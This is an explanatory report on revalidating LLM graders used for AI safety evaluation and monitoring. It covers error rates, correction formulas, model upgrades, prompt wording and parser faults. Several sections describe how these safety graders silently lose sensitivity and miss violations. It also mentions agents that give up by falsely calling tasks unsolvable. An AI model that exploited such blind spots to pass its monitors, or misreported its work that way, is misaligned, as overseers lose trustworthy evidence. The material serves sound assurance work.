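# Revalidating automated graders in AI assurance: triggers, frequency and sample size

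## What a grader's measured accuracy covers

Revalidating an automated grader means checking its verdicts against human judgement again to measure how often it is right. The grader is a program, today usually a large language model with written instructions, that reads another AI system's outputs and gives each a verdict, such as correct or incorrect, or allowed or forbidden. Researchers also call it an autograder or an "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use graders to score new models before release and monitor them afterwards, and auditors use graders to test developers' claims. The verdicts can become evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A claim such as "fewer than 1 in 100 answers break the policy" may rest on many thousands of verdicts that no person has checked.

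Automated graders are used because there is too much material for people to grade. At Pinterest, a language model labels more than a million items a day, roughly a hundred times what human reviewers manage, to measure how much of what users see breaks the site's rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, put the saving per thousand labels at about 95%. The measurements now come out daily instead of monthly or quarterly, as they did when only humans did the labelling. Pinterest's items come from users, but the records of AI systems accumulate in the same way. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, call reading every transcript impractical for large datasets. RAND, a policy research organisation, says the cost and slowness of expert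 grading limit evaluation at scale.

People label a sample of outputs and the grader labels the rest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. A human reference label is the verdict of qualified people on an output. A violation is an output that breaks the rule under test according to this label. The graded system is the AI system that produced the outputs, including its model, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and filters.

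### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

A grader can miss a violation or flag an acceptable output, so its accuracy needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of true violations the grader flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it passes. Both figures come from counting verdicts on a set of outputs that a human and the grader have each judged.

The same counting works for any yes-or-no question. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The study then relied on those two figures for a full set of 65,704 pairs.

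Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, which flags violations and acceptable outputs at the same rate. GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 in the example above. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using J, or a rescaled version of it, to choose between graders, because the difference a grader measures between two systems' violation rates is, on average, the true difference multiplied by J. If one system breaks the rules 10 percentage points more often than another, a grader with a J of 0.6 will on average measure a gap of 6 points.

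When violations are rare, a grader can have higher accuracy than another and still miss more violations. Collot and colleagues compare two graders on 1,000 outputs, of which 8.3% are violations. The first has a sensitivity of 0.76 and an accuracy of 0.85, while the second has a sensitivity of 0.57 and an accuracy of 0.90. The second is more accurate because most outputs are not violations and it wrongly flags fewer of them.

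J has a blind spot of its own. A grader with sensitivity 0.86 and specificity 0.79 has a J of 0.65, and so does a grader with sensitivity 0.65 and perfect specificity. The second misses two and a half times as many violations. Anyone who relies on a grader for a safety claim therefore needs both rates, and J only as a summary. (Some papers count "correct" answers rather than violations as the positive class. That swaps sensitivity with specificity and leaves J unchanged.)

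### How the flagged rate depends on the grader

The share of outputs that a grader flags mixes the behaviour of the graded system with the errors of the grader:

flagged rate = (true violation rate × sensitivity) + (acceptable share × (1 − specificity))

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them violations, and people confirm every flag before it counts. Confirmation removes the false alarms, so the reported rate depends only on how many violations the grader catches. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.86 finds 86 violations, and the developer reports a rate of 0.86%. If the grader's sensitivity then falls to 0.65 and the system doesn't change, the grader finds 65 violations, and the reported rate drops by about a quarter, which looks like a safety improvement on a chart.

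The same fall in sensitivity is harder to see without human confirmation of the flags. If specificity is 0.97, the grader also flags 297 of the 9,900 acceptable outputs, for 383 flags in all. When sensitivity drops to 0.65, the total falls to 362, a change of about 5% that ordinary weekly variation could hide. False alarms can also make up much of the raw rate when violations are rare. By the arithmetic of Dobi and colleagues, if the true rate is 0.1%, a grader that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one acceptable item in a thousand will produce a raw rate nearly double that.

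There is a standard repair. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It runs the formula backwards:

true violation rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ J

With the figures above, (0.0383 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ 0.83 gives 0.01, the true 1%. But the correction needs current error rates. Using the later flagged rate of 0.0362 with the old sensitivity of 0.86 gives 0.75%, again about a quarter too low. When a weak grader flags nothing, as happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for transaction agents, no correction can recover the true rate from the flags.

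How much sensitivity a grader can lose before it matters depends on the safety claim. Suppose the claim requires fewer than 90 violations per 10,000 outputs, and people have confirmed 65 flags. At a sensitivity of 0.86, those flags imply about 76 violations, so the claim holds. It holds only while sensitivity stays above about 0.72, the minimum tolerable sensitivity, since 65 ÷ 0.72 is about 90. In the example, the real sensitivity is 0.65 and there are 100 violations, so the claim is false, but the count of confirmed flags doesn't reveal this.

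### What the figures belong to

A grader's measured sensitivity is an average over the violations in the sample, so it can change with the mix of violations even when the grader stays the same. If a sample contains 80 blatant violations and 20 subtle ones, a grader that flags 95% of the blatant ones and half of the subtle ones finds 76 plus 10, or 86 of the 100. If an update to the model being graded then changes the mix to two subtle violations for every blatant one, the same grader finds 65 of every 100.

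Methods that reuse measured error rates assume that nothing of this kind has happened. Lee and colleagues' correction still works when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the test data, provided the grader behaves the same way given the true label. Collot and colleagues also assume that error rates are stable across the models being compared, and they list this assumption as a limitation. The assumption can be badly wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that one grader had a J of 0.53 on one model's biology answers and 0.18 on another's.

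The measured error rates therefore apply to a particular combination of grader, graded system and data. A validation record describes that combination alongside the error rates, in enough detail for someone else to tell later whether any part of it has changed.

| Part of the record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Grader model | Exact snapshot, provider, any fine-tuning |
| Prompt and rubric | Full text of the instructions and scoring criteria, with version numbers |
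| Sampling settings | Temperature (the degree of randomness), reasoning effort, number of runs per output |
| Parser | Version of the code that turns the grader's reply into a verdict, and its handling of unreadable replies |
| Graded system | Model version, system prompt, tools |
| Filters | Safeguards in force, and those switched off |
| Source of inputs | Origin and dates of the prompts, and the method of sampling |
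| Labelling guide | Version of the instructions to labellers, their number and qualifications, the rule for disagreements |
| Label counts | Number of violations and of acceptable outputs, and how many of each the grader got right |

Much of this is already recommended practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators document the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates, inference and scoring settings, and whether safeguards were on. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance if one has compressed it to save memory. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for AI model reports, also covers whether the developer validated the grader against people, who those people were, and how well the grader agreed with them.

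The entries on the graded system are easier to neglect because they don't describe the grader, but a system prompt alone can change the outputs a grader receives. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5 model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. A grader's error rates in one of those settings may not hold in the other. Readers also need the label counts to judge how precise a figure such as 0.86 is, because it could come from 43 violations out of 50 or from 860 out of 1,000.

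### Revalidating, adjusting and monitoring

Revalidation measures a grader's two error rates again and does not change the grader. A trigger is an event, signal or date that requires someone to revalidate the grader or show why that is unnecessary.

Adjusting a grader means changing it to improve its performance, for example by rewording the rubric or adding an example to the prompt. This often happens in the same sitting as measuring its accuracy. Dubois and colleagues built a grader to detect when AI agents refuse a task, and its labels were 99% accurate on 400 samples. The review still found agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, so the researchers widened their definition of indirect refusal and ran the grader on the validation set again. They needed to rerun it because the first figures described the grader before the edit. The second test somewhat favored the grader, since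 the same validation labels had prompted the edit. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends validating on a held-out set, meaning labels that weren't used in the tuning.

Routine monitoring tracks the grader's output in daily use, chiefly the share of items it flags. This is cheap because it needs no new human labels, but without them a fall in the flagged rate could mean either that the system is behaving better or that the grader has become less sensitive. At Pinterest, an on-call employee gets an alert when the weekly rate shifts by more than a set amount. Staff then rerun the labelling on the same items and send the most influential flagged ones to experts. This exposes false alarms well, but it would not expose missed violations, which carry no flag. For those, Dobi and colleagues depend on a second routine that revalidates the grader a little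 each day by sending a random subsample of that day's items to human reviewers, whatever the grader decided.

### Frozen labelled sets and fresh labelled samples

Whether old human labels can be reused depends on what has changed. A grader-side change affects the grader's model, prompt, rubric, settings or parser. It can happen without the team doing anything, if a provider changes how it serves the model. A system-side change affects the graded system or its users and alters the outputs that reach the grader, such as a new model version or a new group of customers with different requests.

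For a grader-side change, a frozen labelled set, meaning a store of outputs with fixed human labels, is usually enough. Replacing the grader changes neither the outputs nor their labels, so the team can run the new grader over the set and compare its verdicts with the old ones item by item. This takes only computing time. Fiedler likewise says that a new judge needs no new human labelling, provided that someone reruns it on the existing labelled set. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes such a set as the fixed yardstick while engineers rework prompts, and Dobi and colleagues consider a check against it on every model update "non-negotiable". The exception is a new rubric that changes the line between acceptable and forbidden outputs. The stored labels still reflect the old line, so people have to review the affected outputs again.

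After a system-side change, the frozen set still correctly measures the grader's sensitivity on the old system's outputs, but it can hide a drop on the new ones. The grader whose sensitivity fell to 0.65 because violations had become subtler would still score 0.86 on a rerun, as it did before the update, since the stored outputs contain four blatant violations for every subtle one.

Only a fresh sample of the current system's outputs, newly labelled by people, can reveal a drop in the grader's accuracy. The sample has to include outputs the grader passed as well as those it flagged, or it won't show which violations the grader missed. Dubois and colleagues advise this for graders that report only positive detections, and add that labellers should ideally not know the grader's verdict. Such samples are expensive because violations are rare. At a rate of 1%, a thousand randomly chosen outputs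 contain about ten violations, too few to tell 0.86 from 0.65 reliably, so practical designs sample more heavily where violations are likely and then correct for the uneven sampling.

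## Changes to the grader: new model, prompt, rubric or parser

Running the old and new graders on a frozen labelled set shows which verdicts change, and published experiments indicate what to expect. A new model can be stricter or more lenient than the old one, or unable to tell good outputs from bad. Rewording the prompt can change the results just as much, and a small fault in the parser can make a good grader useless.

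### Three upgrades, one set of research proposals

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common belief that newer models grade more harshly. They used models with downloadable weights so that no provider could alter a grader during the experiment. They compared Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2. The old and new versions scored the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt and settings. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals for soundness and identified their flaws. Of the 348 proposals, 48 served as "anchors", a small test set that included 12 clean and 12 flawed proposals. The other 300 formed a wider pool.

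Qwen became more lenient, by 0.31 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.33 on the pool. (The standard deviation measures the typical spread of the scores. Here a third of it is about half a point, on scores that ran from roughly 3 to 8.)

Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the pool, which is small enough to be chance. The pool figure averages larger shifts in opposite directions, since Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the pool and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.

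Mistral's average score rose too, but the average hardly matters because 93% of the new version's pool scores were identical. If a team had used Mistral to select the best 30% of proposals, the upgrade would have changed 59% of the selection. Some of that turnover is noise, since 38% of Mistral 3.1's own top 30% changed when it scored the pool a second time. Compared with repeat runs of this kind, the upgrade added 14 percentage points of turnover for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

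Someone reading Mistral 3.2's replies might not have noticed the problem. The parser read all 252 replies the researchers checked, and the comments were specific to each proposal. When asked to list defects without scoring, Mistral 3.2 found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones, which Mistral 3.1 did not do. Only the step from assessment to score had failed. Changing the temperature made no difference, but rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. On a set of code-review tasks, the same upgrade caused no collapse. Mistral 3.2 was much more lenient than 3.1 but separated buggy code from correct code nearly as well.

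To test whether newer models score differently because they know more about the subject, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma identical facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, an estimate consistent with zero.

### Moved origin, changed order, lost resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a grader's score with a simple model:

score = g(w · z + b)

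Here z is the grader's assessment of an output on each criterion, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is a fixed offset, and g converts the total into a number on the scoring scale. An upgrade can change z, w, b or g.

If only b changes, every score shifts the same way and the ranking stays intact, so a conversion from old scores to new ones can correct for the change. If w changes, some outputs swap places in the ranking. Two proposals that used to score 6 might now score 5 and 7, and no conversion can separate them because their old scores are identical. If g becomes nearly flat, the grader gives almost everything the same score.

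Most safety graders give a yes-or-no verdict, but they can fail in the same ways. Suppose a grader scores outputs for harm from 0 to 10 and flags anything at 6 or above. If an upgrade lowers every score by one point, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, and moving the cut-off to 5 restores both. If the new model gives less weight to dangerous instructions when they are politely phrased, some violations will score below acceptable outputs they used to outrank, and no cut-off will restore the old verdicts. If nearly every output gets a 4, the grader flags almost nothing and Youden's J is close to 0.

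Real upgrades mix these types. Zhang and Yang describe Qwen's change as mostly a moved origin, and a conversion fitted on 40 randomly chosen pool proposals typically removed about three quarters of the average gap. But even a straight-line conversion fitted on the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation between individual proposals, so most of the individual disagreements remained.

### An audit before the switch

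Zhang and Yang propose auditing the new version with about 200 grader calls on labelled anchors before it scores anything that matters. The audit depends partly on "separation", the difference between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, in standard deviations. The checks run in the order shown.

| Failure | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Lost resolution | More than half of the scores on one value, or separation below 0.30 | Do not deploy the new grader |
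| Changed order | Old and new rankings agree less than repeat runs of either version do | Rescore with the new grader, or keep the old one |
| Moved origin | Accept-or-reject decisions differ on more than 10% of anchors | Calibrate the scores on the anchors |

The first check needs both of its triggers. Mistral 3.2's separation was 0.24, so close to the limit that, with a different draw of anchors, this trigger would have missed the problem about half the time. The share of scores on one value was far from its limit.

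The researchers had settled these thresholds after seeing most of the open-weight results, so they tested them on a new pair, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and fixed the separation and disagreement thresholds before calling either model. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, with an average score of 5.25 compared with 5.96. Separation was still healthy at 3.11, but accept-or-reject decisions at a cut-off of 6 differed on 12.5% of anchors, so the audit's recommendation was to calibrate. The researchers then had both models score 220 pool proposals. The shift there was 0.73 standard deviations, and decisions differed on 33% of proposals. Calibration on the anchors reduced this to 19%.

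The audit correctly found a problem but understated its size, and nearly one decision in five still differed after the recommended repair. The GPT test also left out the ranking check, which the figures Zhang and Yang report would have triggered as well. The two versions' rankings of the anchors had an agreement of 0.85 (where 1 means identical), against 0.89 and 0.92 for repeat runs of the same version. The prescribed action would then have been rescoring instead of calibration. All three open-weight upgrades, including Qwen's, also fail the ranking check. Almost any change of model may trigger a check with no margin for small differences, in which case calibration alone would rarely be the prescribed action.

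Zhang and Yang state several limits. Their three upgrades and two pairs of commercial models can refute the claim that new graders are always harsher, since the stronger model was more lenient in the second commercial pair, DeepSeek's Flash and Pro. But so few cases can't show how often upgrades go wrong. Nearly all the evidence comes from research proposals, and the code-review results show that the size and even the direction of a shift depend on the material being graded. The choice of anchors can mislead, as it did with Gemma. Nobody has yet tried the audit on a real replacement that the researchers did not choose, or on a switch between model families. In an exploratory comparison, switching families was at least as disruptive as upgrading within one.

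The audit's thresholds concern scores and rankings, and it also doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. A safety grader could keep a separation far above 0.30 and still fall below the minimum tolerable sensitivity that a safety claim needs. The audit can reject a broken grader with little effort, but a grader that passes still needs its error rates measured on labelled violations.

### Does a better model need a check?

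Newer models are usually more capable, but they may not be better graders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight graders: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. It used four datasets with human judgements. In three, the grader picks the better of two answers, and in the fourth it rates single answers on three levels.

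The study compared each grader with the next one up in its family, running nine tests for Qwen3 and nine for MiniMax. With 18 tests at the usual 5% level, about one would look significant by chance, so the study applied a correction that requires stronger evidence. Two differences remained significant, both between Qwen3's smallest model and the next size up. On LLMBar, a dataset of deliberately tricky pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. None of the MiniMax differences was significant even before the correction, and none exceeded 2.2 percentage points. Larger size did not guarantee higher accuracy. On PandaLM, a broader dataset, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 77% and the 1.7-billion-parameter one scored 78%.

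The upgrades behind the 16 other results may still have changed the graders' verdicts. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the items where exactly one of the two graders is right and tests whether one grader is right on more of these than the other. Suppose a frozen labelled set has 1,000 outputs, 100 of them violations. The old grader catches 86 violations and raises 30 false alarms. The new one catches 66 and raises 10. Each grader is right on 20 outputs where the other is wrong, so accuracy is identical and the test finds no difference, even though sensitivity has fallen from 0.86 to 0.66. Running the test on the violations alone would show 20 changed verdicts, all of them violations that the old grader caught and the new one misses.

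A non-significant result can also mean that the sample was too small. LLMBar has 419 examples, so a difference of two percentage points amounts to about eight verdicts. The section on sample sizes covers how many labels a paired comparison needs. Correcting for many tests sensibly reduces false discoveries, but it also makes real changes easier to miss. For a safety grader, missing a drop in sensitivity is usually worse than detecting one that isn't real.

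To show that an upgrade made no important difference, a team has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the data rule out one that large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied this test to five upgrades of essay graders, using 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. It measured agreement with human scores, where 1 is perfect, and set the margin at 0.02 in either direction. None of the upgrades passed, and agreement clearly changed in four. For the fifth, from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, the plausible range ran from a loss of 0.013 to a gain of 0.030, which is consistent with both no change and a gain larger than the margin. That upgrade also made the grader 71 points harsher on a scale of 0 to 1,000, a shift well beyond chance.

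The largest shift in Sunkavalli's study was between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Version 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than version 4.5, and agreement with human scores fell from 0.36 to 0.25. If a school had switched versions between two years, its pupils would have appeared to get much worse. Correlation with human scores still rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, because a uniform shift doesn't affect correlation. On the study's English essays, version 4.6 was slightly more lenient on average than 4.5, so a team couldn't have assumed that the direction of the shift on one set of essays would hold on another.

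Sometimes the new grader is better. Of Zhang and Yang's six open-weight graders, Gemma 4 tracked the human reviewers' soundness ratings best, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.35 or less for the others. The upgrade to Gemma 4 also added the most turnover to the selection. Better grading is a good reason to switch, but the existing error rates, cut-offs and trend lines still describe the old grader.

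### What pinning a version does and doesn't fix

If a team calls a grader's model by an alias, the provider can point that alias at a new version without telling the team. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) regularly regrades human-labelled items to distinguish such a replacement from a change in the graded system. This method is part of monitoring between revalidations.

Pinning means asking for one dated snapshot of a model instead of an alias. It prevents the kind of jump that Sunkavalli measured between Sonnet versions, and no team should base a safety claim on an unpinned grader if the provider offers pinning. Some people go further and treat a pinned grader running at temperature 0, the least random setting, as a fixed instrument that needs no further checks.

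Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested that idea with four graders on Google's cloud platform. Each grader compared the same pairs of answers ten times, at temperature 0 and with the reported model version constant. On one benchmark of 500 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict between two identical runs in 0.13% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.9%. Across the benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10% of its verdicts. Ayyagari suspects the cause is the way providers process many requests together on shared hardware, but did not test this.

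Most of this noise averages out. The same models were in the top three and top five in all ten Gemini runs, so a violation rate computed from thousands of verdicts should barely move. The noise matters more for single decisions and small labelled sets. If a frozen set contains 100 violations and the grader changes 5% of its verdicts between runs, about five of the verdicts on those violations will differ from one run to the next. A drop from 86 caught to 84 after an upgrade would then mean very little. Running the old grader several times before the switch, and saving every verdict, shows how much variation to expect.

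Those runs have to happen while the old grader is still available. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform retired the older one during the study. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after grading the Portuguese essays but before grading the English ones, and so has no English results for it. Pinning a model version postpones an upgrade, but the provider may choose when that version is retired.

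Zhang and Yang point out that a provider can alter how it serves a dated snapshot, so pinning the snapshot doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. The team's own prompt and parser can also change while the model stays pinned. Even if none of these change, a grader can become less accurate because the outputs it receives have changed.

### Prompts, rubrics and sampling settings

A team controls its own grader prompt, so it can easily log edits but also easily dismiss them as cosmetic. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts for a safety grader, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each prompt to grade six AI systems' replies to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt.

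Most of that spread came from wording alone. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 21.1% with a prompt that began "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% with one that began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points across all 12 prompts. Verdicts on harassment requests never changed, while those on copyright moved by almost 40 points. Prompt wording seems to matter most where the line between harmful and acceptable is debatable.

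Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate. A stricter prompt may have caught more violations or raised more false alarms. A team that edits its prompt and sees the flagged rate double is in the same position until it runs the new prompt on labelled outputs. (If the edit moves the line itself, the labels need revising first.)

The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. The rewording that partly restored the performance of Mistral 3.2 left Mistral 3.1 almost unchanged. A team that tests the new prompt only on the old model, and the new model only with the old prompt, has therefore not tested the combination it plans to use.

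Temperature had less influence on strictness in these experiments. In Sunkavalli's study, lowering it from 0.7 to 0 shifted no grader's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000. It mainly affected consistency. Random sampling caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeat runs, depending on the grader. Still, an upgrade can change the settings unintentionally. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not accept the temperature that Zhang and Yang used for their other graders, so both ran on the provider's defaults.

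### Parsers and fallback rules

A parsing error can affect every verdict of one kind. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, used a grader to mark a small model's answers to trivia questions. The first run reported 190 correct answers, none incorrect, and 10 retracted. The parser had searched each of the grader's replies for "correct" before "incorrect", and because "incorrect" contains "correct", it had counted every wrong answer as right. The researchers noticed because they had already read some wrong answers themselves. They might have missed a less extreme error rate.

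Many parsers try a series of patterns in turn. The one in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as graders, has six levels. It looks for a verdict in a box, then in bold, and if all other levels fail, it takes whichever of "correct" and "incorrect" appears last in the text. An unchanged parser of this kind can behave differently after a model upgrade, because the new model may format its replies differently, so that more of them reach the less reliable levels. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), which tested how well models spot security flaws in code, the method of reading verdicts made almost no difference for most models, but it changed scores by 0.03 to 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 1 for three output formats that the parser couldn't handle.

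When the parser finds no verdict, a fallback rule determines how the output is counted. In an early trial of Ayyagari's, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were unreadable because the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit, without reaching a verdict. Ayyagari had set its reasoning budget unusually low, and forcing the reply into a fixed format almost eliminated the failures. If a grader catches 86% of violations when its reply is readable, but 24% of replies are unreadable and the code passes those outputs by default, sensitivity falls to 0.86 × 0.76, or about 0.65. Flagging them instead raises both sensitivity and false alarms. Leaving them out avoids both effects but may skew the sample, for instance if long outputs cause more failures.

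Even a modest rate of unreadable replies matters when violations are rare. In Zhang's safety experiment, 4.6% of replies were unreadable, about the same as the share of GPT-4.1's answers that counted as harmful. Counting unreadable replies as harmful instead of excluding them more than doubled the spread between grader configurations for two of the six systems.

If a team doesn't record which verdicts its parser failed to read, it can't work out later how those failures affected the results. Yang and colleagues also had pairs of graders debate their verdicts, and one pairing's accuracy rose by 32 percentage points from the first round to the last. But their code had recorded every unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A, and it hadn't saved the raw replies or noted which ones had failed. Some of the gain may have come from unreadable votes becoming readable, so the researchers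 don't attribute it to the debate. By contrast, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts unreadable verdicts as safety failures and reports that none of its 72,620 verdicts were unreadable. If a team saves the grader's raw replies, it can also test a new parser on them without running the grader again.

### Comparing scores from before and after

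Developers meet these problems whenever they publish new safety scores beside old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July 2026, has a table of how often several models avoid disallowed content on difficult prompts. OpenAI says the figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from those published at launch. It intends the table for comparing these models with each other. It says scores from outside the table "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time.

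The caveat therefore allows comparisons within the table but warns against comparing a GPT-5.6 score with one from an earlier report. The warning is sensible, but it omits which graders changed, in which direction and by how much. A reader who sees an improved score since an earlier report can't tell how much of the improvement is due to the model.

A change of method can also prevent a developer from checking its own predictions. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast how often the model would produce disallowed content in use. By the GPT-5.6 report, it had real figures to compare with the forecast, but it judged a fair comparison infeasible because it had changed its simulation pipeline so much. A developer that changes its grader can keep old and new scores comparable by running both graders on the same stored outputs and publishing both results. The difference between the results is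 the part of any later change in scores that comes from the grader, at least for outputs like the stored ones.

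## Changes to the system being graded: new versions, fine-tunes, system prompts and filters

An update to the graded system can make an unchanged grader less accurate in two ways. It can change the mix of violations, as in the earlier example of blatant and subtle ones. It can also change the wording and format of the outputs, for example by turning a list of instructions into a story, which matters because many graders' verdicts depend on wording and format as well as content.

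Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, measured how much a grader's accuracy depends on the kind of error. Seven graders chose between a correct answer and one with a planted error. On 245 of the harder pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate grader overall, at 90%, but it was only 59% accurate when the flawed answer left out an important qualification. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 81% accurate overall and 71% accurate on those omissions. If an update made an AI system stop inventing facts but start leaving out important qualifications, Sonnet would become less accurate at grading it without having changed, and Haiku might become the better grader.

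### New versions and replacement models

Several studies provide direct evidence that replacing the model being graded can change a grader's error rates. They ran the same grader on different models' outputs and compared its verdicts with known answers.

Fiedler had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels. The graders' Youden's J was as follows:

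| Subject | Grader | J on Qwen 2.5's answers | J on Gemma 3's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The differences in maths are small enough to be chance, but those in biology are not. In this study "positive" means a correct answer, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. It rejected 40% of Qwen 2.5's wrong answers and 35% of Gemma 3's, a difference that could be chance. Gemma 3's lower J therefore came mostly from the grader rejecting correct answers. A safety grader that wrongly failed a new system's acceptable responses in the same way would make the system look worse than it is.

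The opposite happened in engineering, another subject Fiedler tested. Mistral Large caught 80% of Qwen 2.5's wrong answers but only 64% of Gemma 3's, a larger gap than chance would explain. The difference in J, 0.45 against 0.34, was small enough to be chance, partly because the grader accepted slightly more of Gemma 3's correct answers. If wrong answers were violations, a team that compared only J could have missed a 16-point drop in sensitivity.

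Fiedler also simulated a team that replaces Qwen 2.5 with Gemma 3, has no labels for the new model's answers, and so corrects both models' scores using the error rates measured on Qwen 2.5. In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate by 5 percentage points, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The grader had rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and almost none of Qwen 2.5's. The correction divides this gap by the old J of 0.38, which widens it to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The corrected estimate was therefore further from the truth than the raw one, but still appeared statistically significant.

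The size of such an error follows from a formula that Fiedler derives. With violations as the positive class, it reads:

error in the corrected violation rate = (v × change in sensitivity − (1 − v) × change in specificity) ÷ old J

Suppose the true violation rate, v, is 1% and the grader used to have a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.97. If sensitivity falls to 0.65, the corrected rate is 0.25 percentage points too low. If specificity falls to 0.96 instead, the corrected rate is 1.2 points too high, and the team reports 2.2%. When violations are rare, a slight increase in false alarms can distort the estimate more than a large drop in sensitivity, unless people confirm the flags.

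A stable J doesn't make it safe to reuse a grader's error rates. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 were almost equally accurate in maths, and neither grader's J differed clearly between them. But when Mistral Large was the grader, reusing its error rates from Qwen 2.5 put Gemma 3 behind by 9 points, with an interval from 3 to 16. Fiedler therefore treats a clear difference in J as a reason not to reuse error rates, but doesn't treat the absence of one as evidence that reuse is safe.

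Measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence in biology. But because J was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, the interval for the difference between the models ran from −0.64 to +0.53, too wide to show which was better. A low J also raises the number of human labels needed for a given precision. A method that relies more on the human labels and gives a weak grader little weight correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points instead of 5.

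Fiedler's two models come from different developers, so the switch is more like a replacement than an update. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, compared generations of models. They trained three open-weight models to pick the correct answer from pairs written by older models such as Gemma 2 and Qwen 2. They then tested these graders on answers from newer, stronger models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The older and newer test answers were to the same questions, none of which had appeared in training. A grader had to pick the correct answer whichever of the two came first, so random guessing would score about 25%.

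The table shows accuracy on difficult maths problems, before training and after the one of three training methods that combined the other two.

| Grader | Untrained, older answers | Untrained, newer answers | Trained, older answers | Trained, newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
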